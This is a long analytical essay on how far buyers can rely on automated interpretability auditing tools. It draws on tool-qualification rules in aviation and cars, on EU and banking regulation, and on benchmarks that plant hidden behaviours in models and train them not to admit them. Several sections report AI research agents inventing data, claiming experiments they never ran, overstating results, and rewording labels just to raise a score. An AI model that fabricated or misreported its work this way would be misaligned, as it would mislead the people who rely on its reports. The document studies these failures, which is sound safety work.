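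The medical director may still come to think the tool is reliable, because its clean reports would be right about 93 percent of the time with the lower sensitivity and 95 percent with the higher. But a tool that called every model sound without examining any would be right 90 percent of the time.

Displacement needs two more quantities. Suppose the company's other checks catch a share c0 of faults if it doesn't buy the tool, and c1 if it does. Without the tool, a share 1 − c0 of faults slips through. With it, the share is (1 − s)(1 − c1), because a fault now has to get past both the tool and whatever remains of the other checks. The purchase makes things worse when

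(1 − s)(1 − c1) > 1 − c0.

If the other checks would catch 70 percent of faults without the tool, 30 in every 100 would go undetected. The table shows how many go undetected with the tool.

| Faults the other checks still catch | Faults missed, s = 35.5% | Faults missed, s = 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 70 in 100 | 19 | 13 |
| 50 in 100 | 32 | 21 |
| 20 in 100 | 52 | 34 |
| None | 65 | 42 |

The weaker tool breaks even at a c1 of 53.5 percent. If the company's other checks lose a quarter of their effect, the company would be safer without the tool. The stronger tool breaks even at 28.6 percent, so the other checks would have to lose almost three-fifths of their effect. Either tool does harm if it replaces the other checks altogether.

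A buyer with no other checks ends up worse off only if the tool leads it to use the model more. Expected harm breaks even when use reaches 1/(1 − s) times the original plan, which is 1.55 times with the weaker tool and 2.4 times with the stronger. If the clinic company had planned to rank 10,000 messages a month, it could rank about 15,500 with the weaker tool or 24,000 with the stronger before the expected harm exceeded that of the original plan. For a buyer that does have other checks, the effects of greater use and weaker checks multiply. A company that doubles its use of the model and lets its other checks slip from 70 to 60 percent ends up worse off with either tool. These figures leave out the benefits of greater use if the model is sound.

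c0 stands for what the clinic company would have done without the tool, so the company doesn't necessarily belong with the buyers who have no other checks, even though its old messages include too few from patients with halting English to reveal the fault. If the medical director would otherwise have insisted on collecting new messages, a clean report that ends the discussion prevents a check that might have caught most such faults.

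The results depend heavily on the assumption that the tool and the other checks miss faults independently. Under that assumption, when the other checks catch 70 in 100 faults and stay in place, the weaker tool reduces the number missed from 30 to 19. The number would stay at 30 if the tool found only faults that the other checks also find, and could fall to zero if it were good at finding exactly the ones they miss. Supporters can reasonably hope that the tool catches more of the missed faults than independence implies, but they would have to show this with faults that output tests had already missed.

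The calculation also assumes that the company acts on every alarm. With these figures, only 28 percent of the weaker tool's alarms and 39 percent of the stronger tool's are real. A company that has chased several false alarms may begin to ignore alarms. If it acts on only half of the real ones, the weaker tool's effective sensitivity drops to about 18 percent, and buying it does harm if the other checks catch less than about 64 percent.

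### Whether the tool is to blame

Supporters can reply that every loss in this calculation comes from how the company uses the tool. If c1 equals c0 and the company doesn't deploy more, any sensitivity above zero reduces the number of faults that go undetected, provided the tool finds some that the other checks miss. Several of the critics would agree. Barez and colleagues want interpretability to be one layer of defense among several, and Huang and Hooker call it one input into governance. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* argues that overlapping audits generally catch more risks, but lists false confidence and safety-washing among the possible limitations of audits.

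The reply is right about the arithmetic, but a company that sells a "health check" to people who can't evaluate it should expect some of them to read a clean result as good health. These buyers also need information they can't produce themselves to use the tool well. Barez and colleagues say that automated systems should report estimated error rates alongside their findings, and that the systems' makers should run known-answer tests. If a vendor leaves out the error rate, it is hard to blame the clinic company for overestimating what a clean report is worth.

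None of the critics measures how often buyers cut back their other checks, which is the most important unknown here. The clinic company could protect itself by deciding, before it opens the report, which checks will continue and how many clinics will use the model, and by refusing to relax either plan just because the report is clean. It would then be paying $12,000 a year only for the chance of a warning, and the medical director would have to decide whether that is worth it.

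## The view that it depends on who has tested the tool

A third view is that buyers don't need to understand a tool if someone competent has measured how well it works for their purpose and they can read the result. The medical director's decision would be easier if the report came with a measured error rate. Suppose an independent tester had tried the tool on models that sort medical messages, and the tool had found 57 of 60 planted language biases and raised 4 false alarms on 60 sound models. If 10 percent of such models have the fault, a clean report would lower the chance that the director's model has it to about 0.6 percent. The director could use that figure without knowing what an autoencoder is. Without any measurement, even an interpretability researcher would struggle to say how much a clean report should lower that chance.

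The condition that the test must match the buyer's purpose is hard to meet. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on a feature that seemed to represent a model's refusal of harmful requests. Researchers had identified the feature using chat-formatted text, and it failed to generalize when they gave the same model ordinary web text. A vendor's good results on chatbots may therefore be weak evidence that its tool will work on the clinic company's model, which sorts patients' messages.

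### Tools that replace a check

Aviation has long faced a similar problem. Engineers who write flight software use other software to check it, and sometimes nobody rechecks the result. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, and its companion on tools, DO-330, set out when engineers must first "qualify" a tool, which means producing evidence that it does its job in their project. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), they must do so when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a step the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. They don't have to qualify a compiler, because they test the program it produces.

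This rule treats a warning differently from a clean report. The clinic company's engineers can test a warning about informal writing with pairs of messages, so they don't have to trust the tool. They can't verify a clean report without repeating the whole search by some other means, so somebody has to qualify the tool if they want to rely on the report.

The amount of evidence required depends on what the tool could do wrong. A program that writes flight code can put an error into the aircraft, while a checking tool can only miss one. Qualification involves 76 objectives for a code-writing program at the highest level, and 14 for a tool at the lowest level, which covers most tools. Engineers at the lowest level treat the tool as a black box and need no record of how its developer built it. This is good evidence for the third view, because a very cautious industry lets people rely on tools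 they have never looked inside.

A checking tool falls into a stricter category if engineers use it to justify dropping a different check. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that airborne software goes through several layers of verification to improve the chance of catching errors, and that using a tool this way removes a layer. For the two most critical classes of software, the tool then needs documents that describe everything it does and give some detail of its architecture, and somebody must verify that it meets its own requirements.

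The same interpretability tool could fall anywhere in this scheme, depending on how it is used. If the clinic company uses it only for ideas and bases no claims on its reports, it needs no qualification. If the company uses a clean report as its evidence that the model treats halting English fairly, the tool belongs at the lowest level. If the company cancels the nurse's weekly rereading of low-ranked messages because of the report, the tool moves to the stricter category. If the engineers let the agent edit the model, as a Goodfire researcher did with the neuron that counted drinks, the tool can introduce faults and belongs in the same category as programs that write flight code.

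Vendors can do much of the work of qualification, and many aviation vendors sell packages of test results and documents for this purpose. The user still has duties. Pothon lists writing down what the tool must do, installing it where it will run, and testing there that it meets the need. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) is stricter and says that the user has full responsibility and that a qualification holds only for a specific application.

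A qualification can also expire. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the American aviation regulator, tells users of older checking tools to analyze any change to the tool or its surroundings and then verify or qualify it again. This would be hard to follow for a product built around an AI agent, because the vendor may replace the underlying language model several times a year, and each replacement could change what the agent finds.

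The comparison with aviation has limits. A program that checks code against a style standard has a precise job, but nobody can write a complete specification for "find anything in this model that might harm patients". An agent may also write two different reports about the same model. The clinic company could avoid the specification problem by asking a narrower question, such as whether the model rates a message at least one level less urgent when it is written in halting English. A tester can measure how often the tool answers that correctly.

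The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, makes the link between a tool and the surrounding checks more explicit. Engineers ask whether a malfunction in the tool could introduce or miss an error that matters for safety. If it could, they rate their confidence that something will prevent or detect the malfunction. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* lists the ratings as high, medium and "all other cases". The engineers have to qualify the tool unless their confidence is high.

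A missed bias could harm patients, so the clinic company's rating would depend on its other checks. Suppose that 1 in 100 low-ranked messages is urgent and the model ranked it low because of its English. A nurse who rereads 200 low-ranked messages a week would see about two of these, though it might take months to notice the pattern. The company could perhaps claim medium confidence. If it then cancels the rereading, its confidence falls to the bottom rating and it needs stronger evidence about the tool, even though the tool hasn't changed. A company that followed this procedure would have to consider the critics' worry about dropped checks before it dropped any.

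*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) lists several ways to qualify a tool under the standard, including testing it, evaluating how its developer built it, and citing confidence from past use. Past use would be poor evidence for an interpretability tool. Nothing visibly breaks when a tool misses a hidden bias, so a vendor could have hundreds of satisfied customers even if its tool had low sensitivity.

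### The intelligent customer

Nuclear regulators also make demands of the buyer. Plant operators hire contractors for much of their specialized work, but regulators such as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expect the operator to remain an "intelligent customer". The operator must know what work it needs and why, specify it, supervise the contractor, and review the results technically. It must know enough to notice when a contractor has answered the wrong question, even if it couldn't do the work itself.

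The clinic company would not meet this requirement, because none of its staff could review a study of a model's activations. If health regulators applied the nuclear rule strictly, buyers without experts could not rely on packaged tools.

A defender of the third view can reply that the buyer could review how the tool was tested and leave others to judge how it works. The company's engineers would need to ask which faults the tester planted, how many there were, what kind of model contained them, who ran the test, and whether the vendor has changed the tool since. People who train models for a living already ask similar questions about their own test data and could probably learn to ask these in a few days, but they would need far longer to learn to judge an autoencoder. The medical director could judge whether the planted faults would matter to patients.

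I think this reply succeeds only in part.

The engineers could judge a test they are shown, but they might not notice a missing one, such as a test on short messages or on a second language. A nuclear operator also has a large technical staff and regular visits from inspectors, while the clinic company has three engineers with other work to do. Several small companies could share one specialist to read test results for them.

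### Testing a tool on known answers

The statistics of a known-answer test are simple. Suppose a tester plants n faults, and the tool has the same chance s of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all of them is sⁿ. A tool with a sensitivity of 81 percent would find 14 out of 14 only about one time in twenty. So if a tool does find all 14, the tester can be fairly confident that its sensitivity is at least 81 percent. Setting sⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the general formula for this 95 percent lower bound:

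s = 0.05^(1/n).

The table gives the bound on sensitivity for tests of several sizes, both for a tool that finds every fault in the test and for one that misses a single fault. The last column gives the chance that a model is faulty after a clean report from a tool that found every fault, if its true sensitivity is only as high as the bound. This assumes that 10 percent of models are faulty and that the false-alarm rate is 10 percent.

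| Planted faults | Lower bound, all found | Lower bound, one missed | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 34% | 5.3% |
| 14 | 81% | 70% | 2.3% |
| 29 | 90% | 85% | 1.2% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% | 0.6% |

A vendor who advertises that its tool found all five planted faults has shown rather little, since a tool that misses almost half of all faults could do the same by luck. To show that a tool catches at least 95 percent of faults, a tester needs 59 planted faults if the tool misses none, and 93 if it misses one.

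The test must also include sound models, because a tool that reports a fault in every model would find all the planted faults. If the tool reports no faults in 59 sound models, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 5 percent. The person running the tool should not know which models have planted faults.

A full test, with 59 faulty models and 59 sound ones, is too large for one small buyer. Even at one experiment per model, the clinic company would need 12 to 24 weeks to examine all 118 models on a Silico subscription. It makes more sense for a vendor or an independent laboratory to run the test once for many buyers, who can then add a few cases of their own.

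The formula assumes that the faults are independent pieces of evidence. If a tester makes 59 models by the same recipe and changes only which patient group the model gives lower scores, a tool that has learned to detect the recipe will find all 59 faults, so the test would be closer to one trial than to 59.

A harder problem is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Training a model to mark down halting English will probably produce a strong, consistent bias, while a bias picked up from old medical records may be weaker and mixed up with legitimate signs of urgency. If the tool finds 95 percent of planted faults but only 60 percent of natural ones, the chance of a fault after a clean report is 4.7 percent, but the buyer will believe it is 0.6 percent. Testers can reduce this gap by including models whose faults were discovered in use. OpenAI, for example, could try a tool on the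 version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. Such cases are more realistic but rare, and the companies that own the models may not share them.

Vendors can also tune their tools to a public test. AuditBench's models with planted behaviors are available to researchers, so they are useful for comparing methods but also easy to practice on. Repeated attempts can produce a misleadingly high score even when the vendor is honest. If a vendor tries ten versions of a tool, each with a sensitivity of 81 percent, on separate sets of 14 faults, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one version finds all 14. An independent tester can prevent much of this by keeping the faults secret, replacing them regularly, and publishing the results of every attempt.

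Buyers can test a tool on their own models without planting faults in them. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability can serve as a form of evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. The clinic company could use the tool to predict which of a hundred new messages will change rank when an engineer corrects the grammar, then make the corrections and check. It could also run the tool twice and compare the reports. If the tool fails either test, the company has good reason to distrust it. If the tool passes both, it may still have missed a different fault, because these tests only check what it did report.

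### What the law expects of the reader

European law already sets requirements for the people who oversee high-risk AI systems. The clinic company's model might count as high-risk if the company operated in Europe, since the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, and AI in many medical devices also qualifies. As of July 27, 2026, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a provider, the company that develops a system, to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

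These articles assume a capable reader but don't require that reader to know anything about interpretability research. They also concern oversight of a system in use, and Article 14 sets no accuracy standard for the interpretation tools it mentions. An overseer could follow the advice to be wary of the model's output and still trust an interpretation tool's report about the model.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The clinic company might well be both provider and deployer, because it trained the model further and uses it. It would then have to explain the model's limitations to its own staff, although it bought the tool because it didn't know those limitations.

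The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's list and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Lewis Silkin calls this postponement the most consequential change in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The regulation also weakened a broader duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support" their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

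Another provision could help buyers get test results. The provider of a high-risk system and a supplier of tools "used or integrated in" it must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It is unclear whether this covers a tool that only inspects the system, though the original Act's recitals mention testing and evaluation among suppliers' services. If such tools are covered, the clinic company would have a legal basis for asking a vendor such as Goodfire for information that the vendor's "as is" terms do not promise. The provision exempts free, open-source tools, so it probably wouldn't apply to Kiji Inspector.

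American bank regulators have thought about purchased models for longer. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, was the standard reference until April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", critical analysis by objective experts with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model changed. It applies the same principles to vendors' products, even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The bank's own staff or outside parties can validate such a product, but the bank should understand its design and performance and oversee any outside help.

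This is close to the third view, since a bank may use outside expertise where it lacks its own. The guidance suggests that interpretability measures may be a more practical way to assess some models than studying their theoretical construction. A bank that used a packaged tool for this would still need someone to validate the tool.

However, the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which rules out an interpretability agent and many of the models it would examine. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which are the most likely to have experts already. The guidance itself is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. Banks can also validate ordinary models more easily because they eventually learn which borrowers repaid their loans, whereas there may never be a comparable test of a tool's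 claim that a model has no hidden loyalty.

### Accredited auditors

A buyer who can't test a tool can hire an auditor, but may be no better at judging auditors than at judging tools. Accreditation would leave judging auditors to a body with the knowledge to do it. The AI Act has a system like this, in which national authorities designate "notified bodies" to assess certain high-risk products. The Digital Omnibus added a list of codes that define what each body may assess, with separate codes for text-processing systems, generative AI, and emerging technologies including agentic AI.

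The codes classify the system under assessment, and none covers skill in judging interpretability tools. The list covers only AI in regulated products and some biometric systems, and companies generally assess other high-risk uses themselves. A notified body would probably assess the clinic company's model only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment. The EU's AI Office may also appoint independent auditors for the systems it supervises directly.

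Other proposals would build up the auditing profession as a whole. Manheim and colleagues, who warned that poor audits can do harm, want standards boards that would keep revising audit methods as AI changes. The British government's 2025 plan for AI assurance starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for auditors, which could later support professional certification.

Credentials like these would help a buyer avoid incompetent auditors, but an accredited auditor who runs a packaged tool and signs its report adds little evidence about the model. An accrediting body could address this by testing auditors and their tools together. It would send each auditor a mixture of sound models and models with hidden faults, ideally disguised as ordinary work, and publish how many faults the auditor found and how many false alarms they raised. An auditor with a good record on medical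 models could then examine the clinic company's model, and the medical director would have an error rate to go with the report.

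## How often interpretability agents are wrong, and whether the report shows it

AuditBench is a known-answer test for auditing agents, and its results come closest to the error rate the medical director wants. Sheshadri and colleagues built its 56 faulty models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, by planting each of 14 hidden behaviors in four models. The behaviors include flattering every user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. For each behavior, the researchers trained two models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it and two on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Models trained this way often reveal the behavior when asked directly, so the researchers also trained them not to, using a milder method on half of the models and a more effective one on the rest.

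The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could chat with the faulty model, and in most versions of the test it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to narrow its findings to at most ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of these guesses captured the planted behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. The table gives some of the results.

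| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Many varied pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied questions with the first words of the answer already filled in | 51.6% |
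| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

When the agent could only chat with the model, it missed the fault in almost two-thirds of its runs, although the researchers had told it that there was one. Each of the three best tools has a second AI model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all on the faulty model and gives the agent the results. None of the three examines the model's internals. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, its success rate stayed at about 35 percent.

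Five of the tools read or changed activations. On the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the models with the more effective training, they lowered it by three to four points. Sparse autoencoders, which Goodfire had published for this model, made little difference overall for any group. These results are a problem for vendors whose selling point is access to the internals, and they may even be too favorable. Narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, and Sheshadri and colleagues think that faults that arise naturally may be more diffuse and harder to find. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the models that agents can run on now, and a stronger agent would probably make better use of the same tools.

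The way a model acquired its fault mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest. The hardest group had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confession. On that group, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. A vendor could truthfully advertise the best tool's 86.6 percent success rate, which comes from the easiest group. The clinic company's model is more like the harder models because the company trained it on examples, not on descriptions of a fault, although nobody trained it to hide anything.

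Running the agent again helps with some faults much more than with others. In one easy-group model that was skeptical of any law regulating AI, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. At that rate, ten runs would have about a 48 percent chance of finding it at least once and would produce up to a hundred guesses. With sparse autoencoders, the agent found the same bias in 8 of 16 runs, so three runs would have an 88 percent chance. A buyer that depends on the vendor to choose the tool can't tell which of these situations it is in.

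A newer method did better on part of the benchmark. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used versions of the faulty models built on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. An initial check found that seven of 13 such models clearly showed the planted behavior. Under a standard set in advance, a model had to show it in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen model did. The method worked on all seven. The other six illustrate a risk of known-answer tests, which may give a tool a bad score for missing faults that seldom appear.

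### Clues the agent had and did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues found a "tool-to-agent gap," in which a tool could produce the right clue without helping the agent. Agents sometimes neglected their tools, and those that could ask the model to continue raw text didn't do so at all in two-thirds of their runs. Agents that could choose the first words of the model's answer often chose words the model would have used anyway.

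Other tools distracted the agents, which then did worse than agents with less information. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents with only chat, and in half of these runs they used their questions to pursue suspicions taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering toward honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed up on these false confessions.

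The agents could also fail to recognize what a good clue meant. Some of the faulty models cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into the program. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the fault. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating.

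A programmer who saw that feature in an appendix might make the connection that the agent had missed. Similarly, the medical director might stop at a feature labeled "missing articles and verb endings" even if the agent had rated it unimportant. A buyer therefore has good reason to ask for the full list of features and have somebody who knows the patients read it. A two-page summary would contain only what the agent had selected as relevant, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

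### False alarms with real quotations

Even a successful run in AuditBench can leave the reader with nine wrong guesses and one right one, and nothing that reliably shows which is right. If a hundred runs with the best tool each produced ten different guesses, only 58 of the 1,000 guesses would be right. The clinic company's engineers could test a guess by trying the suspected trigger on the model, but they would have to do this for every guess on the list.

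The agent's instructions encourage long lists of guesses. They state that somebody has planted a behavior, call for close to the maximum number of guesses if the evidence supports that many, and discourage deleting a weak candidate merely because another looks stronger. This makes sense in an experiment that compares tools, but all 56 models were faulty, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. An agent with the same instructions would probably list several faults in a sound model too. The success rates of 35.5 and 58 percent are therefore generous estimates of the sensitivity of a product that must also pass sound models.

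*Distill to Detect* (2026) used the same investigator under stricter rules. The agent was told that the model might contain a hidden behavior and that it should look for some kind of preference, much as the clinic company could ask its tool specifically about halting English. The paper counted a success only if the final report named the exact preference planted in the model, such as one for owls or for Fanta. A vague conclusion that the model seemed biased counted as a failure.

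The best evidence on false alarms comes from a check that Sheshadri and colleagues made on their own work. An AI model read 11,060 transcripts of investigations and flagged any strange behavior apart from the planted one. One flagged behavior was real. In a fifth of the transcripts, the faulty model continued past the end of its answer and wrote the user's next message. The researchers traced this to an error in their training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. They could not reliably reproduce the other flagged behaviors, which appeared in fewer than 1 percent of about 17,000 new answers.

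Nobody had planted the fault with the user's messages, so its discovery is a real success for automatic auditing. The behaviors that did not recur show how a false alarm can look convincing. The investigator's instructions require word-for-word quotations as evidence, but a model may have given the quoted answer only once, and a reader would take it as typical. The engineers could guard against this by sending the same prompt twenty times, which requires no knowledge of interpretability.

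### Right answers the agent already knew

An agent can also reach a correct conclusion without discovering it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six problems that human researchers had already solved, each about a circuit in a language model. In the best known, GPT-2 Small has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had traced this ability to 18 attention heads, components that move information from one token to another, and sorted them into six groups by function.

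The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. It received the list of components and 20 prompts, designed its own experiments and described what each component does, using about 14 tool calls per component. A second AI model, GPT-5, then matched these descriptions with the published ones. The agent looked competitive with the experts by this measure.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John circuit, without letting it run experiments. Claude listed the heads by number and gave their functions. During the original analysis, it had not mentioned recognizing the problem, and most of its descriptions had not used the published terms. In another problem, which involved remembering which object is in which box, Claude did not claim to know the published answer but could guess an explanation close to it. A simpler system, in which Claude interpreted a fixed set of results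 and designed no experiments, did about as well as the agent.

Memory was not the whole explanation. The researchers replaced the results of the agent's experiments with a mixture,

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result,

and raised α from 0 to 1. If the agent had relied only on memory, the noise would have made little difference. Its descriptions became much less accurate once α exceeded 0.7, so it was using the evidence. Below that level they hardly changed, which could mean that memory was filling the gaps or that enough of the real pattern had survived.

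Nobody could detect this problem from the finished report, because it would describe experiments followed by a correct conclusion. No published paper describes the clinic company's model, so the agent can't remember the answer. It could still guess that a model for sorting patients' messages relies on symptoms, age and words such as "urgent". The medical director would find this convincing because anyone would expect it. The report might be right about those influences and still miss the unexpected one. An agent could also guess correctly on AuditBench, since flattery is a common fault in chatbots and the agent has ten tries. Making agents stronger won't by itself solve this problem, because stronger agents have probably read more of the published answers.

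The experts' answers were not always reliable either. One published study described a head in another small model as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42 percent of them. An agent that checked carefully and disagreed with the published description would have lost points.

They therefore propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. In a good grouping, swaps within a group change the output little and swaps between groups change it more. A standard score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. On the Mary-and-John circuit, random groups scored −0.28, the experts' groups 0.21, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. The agent's work was better than chance but usually worse than the experts',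 and it varied a good deal between runs, so a buyer who pays for only one run may get a result that is much better or worse than the average.

### Labels that earn high scores

Wrong labels are a more ordinary error. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the labels that Delphi produced for 50 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Delphi is a widely used program that shows a language model passages in which a feature is active and asks it to describe the pattern. It is not an agent and runs no experiments. Of the 50 labels, 19 failed the researchers' criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature actually predicts what comes next. Two were factually wrong, and three were too long or unclear to be useful.

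Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could test its hypotheses on new text and steer the model under study. They also asked interpretability experts to write labels by hand. They compared the labels for the 27 features that Delphi, the agent and the experts had all labeled. They used a standard score that measures, among other things, whether a language model can use a label to predict where the feature is active. Delphi's labels scored 83.8 percent, the agent's 81.6 percent and the experts' 67.6 percent.

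One example shows why the experts did so badly. Delphi labeled a feature "The phrase 'so far'", and the label scored 97.5 percent on predicting which sentences activate the feature. The expert wrote that the feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and also to "to" in "to date". This label was more complete but scored 59 percent, because its qualifications were hard for the scoring model to apply. The evidence is limited, since the experts wrote their labels to meet the researchers' own criteria and the comparison covered only 27 features of one small model, but it is a reason to doubt that the score measures whether a label is right.

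The agent learned to pursue the score. In one run it tested four theories about a feature, then reworded its answer 45 times to gain two percentage points, without running any more experiments. Steering could have revealed the features that predict the next word, but the agent seldom used it because it did not raise the score. In several runs the agent found a correct explanation and later replaced it with a worse one.

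This matters to buyers because the standard score includes fuzzing, the check that Dataiku uses for the labels in Kiji Inspector. If a report gave the clinic company a list of features and their labels' accuracy, the engineers would trust a label with 97 percent more than one with 59 percent. To find out whether that trust was misplaced, they would need access to the tool. They could then write a few sentences that should activate the feature and a few that shouldn't, and see which ones do.

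An agent that does this systematically can find errors that matter. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that tests each explanation on 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 that should not. One feature had been automatically labeled as expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent's tests showed that it responded to informal French. Someone searching the original labels for an influence of language would have missed this feature, much as the medical director might miss the feature for halting English. The system also reports when a feature seems to have several unrelated meanings, and any reader can see this warning.

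The overall results are weak evidence that refinement usually helps, although the French example shows that it can. A refined label ranked above the original for 83 percent of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, and for 79 percent of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the agent could produce up to four refined labels for each feature. If four refined labels and the original were equally good, a refined one would come first 80 percent of the time by chance. The ranking also uses some of the measures on which the careful human labels had done badly.

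### Experiments that never took place

Unlike the agents in AuditBench, some research agents tested by Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025) in *MechEvalAgent* reported work they had not done. One agent claimed to have run ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a model to see whether its behavior changes, but its code contained none. Agents also claimed to have shown that something caused a behavior when their checks could not have shown causation. The terminology would not reveal these errors to a reader, because the report would use the right technical terms in the right places.

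A larger study, *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how common such problems are. It examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an AI agent and 10 by human researchers. Its reviewer, also called MechEvalAgent, is an AI agent that reads the report, inspects the code and reruns it. More than 90 percent of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80 percent failed at least one check of whether the claims fit the evidence and the plan.

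These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because many failures were minor, such as a missing software package, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three of the reviewer's runs. Human researchers made similar mistakes. One published project had no code for two of its reported experiments. It is more worrying that 7 of the 30 projects had conclusions without enough justification. The table lists four errors by AI agents and what a reader without the code could have noticed.

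| Error | What the report alone could reveal |
|---|---|
| The agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its account of a circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's performance | The contradiction, if the report gives the figure and the reader knows that it should be near 100% |
| The agent calculated a correlation from the first 20 examples only, and did not mention this | Nothing |
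| Removing the supposedly important parts affected the model only 0.73 times as much as removing random parts | The contradiction, if the report includes the comparison |
| The agent gave a figure of +0.13 as an average over a whole task, but it came from translation alone | Nothing |

Readers can't detect two of the four errors without the code or the underlying results. A careful engineer might catch the other two, since a negative percentage looks odd and the comparison with random parts is easy to understand once somebody points it out. An agent could make its work look better by leaving out the numbers, which would remove both clues.

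Bai and colleagues also compared the AI reviewer's pass-or-fail judgments with those of human experts who had reproduced the projects. When the reviewer could read and run the code, it agreed with the experts more than 80 percent of the time. When it could not see the code, or could see it but not run it, agreement fell to about 45 percent on average, below the roughly 50 percent that coin tosses would produce. The restricted reviewers often failed work that the experts had passed, so being stricter did not make up for being unable to check the work fully.

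Experts with full access also missed many problems. They found 87 in the 30 projects. The AI reviewer found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts had overlooked. If all these problems were real, the experts missed 51 of 138, or 37 percent, despite spending an average of 2.2 hours on each project. The figure is rough because the three experts were authors of the study and each project had only one expert reviewer. It still suggests that an interpretability specialist who spent an afternoon on the clinic company's report could easily overlook something important.

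### Critics, and what Silico does now

Goodfire reported similar errors in its October 2025 account of working with research agents, which it described as "biased toward optimism". When a bug kept one agent from producing its final results, the agent made up data to show the trend it expected. Others presented poor results as good ones. One described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal" (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1). An agent might also emphasize the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result. The clinic company's engineers know what an F1 score is and could object to that description, but they could not recognize invented data unless the agent had labeled it.

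Goodfire's explanation is that an agent writing software can usually run tests to check whether its program works, but research has no equivalent. In research, an agent has to decide for itself when an experiment is finished and whether a result is too good to be true. The company expected many of these faults to disappear as models improved.

Until then, Goodfire's remedy was to use critic agents. One kind reviews finished experiments, another watches work in progress and intervenes when the agent takes a shortcut, and a third answers a researcher's questions about what the agent is doing. In one example from Goodfire, GPT-5 found an error in experimental code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Using a critic from a different company seems sensible, because two models with different training are less likely to make the same mistake. The example shows that critics can catch errors, but not how many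 they miss.

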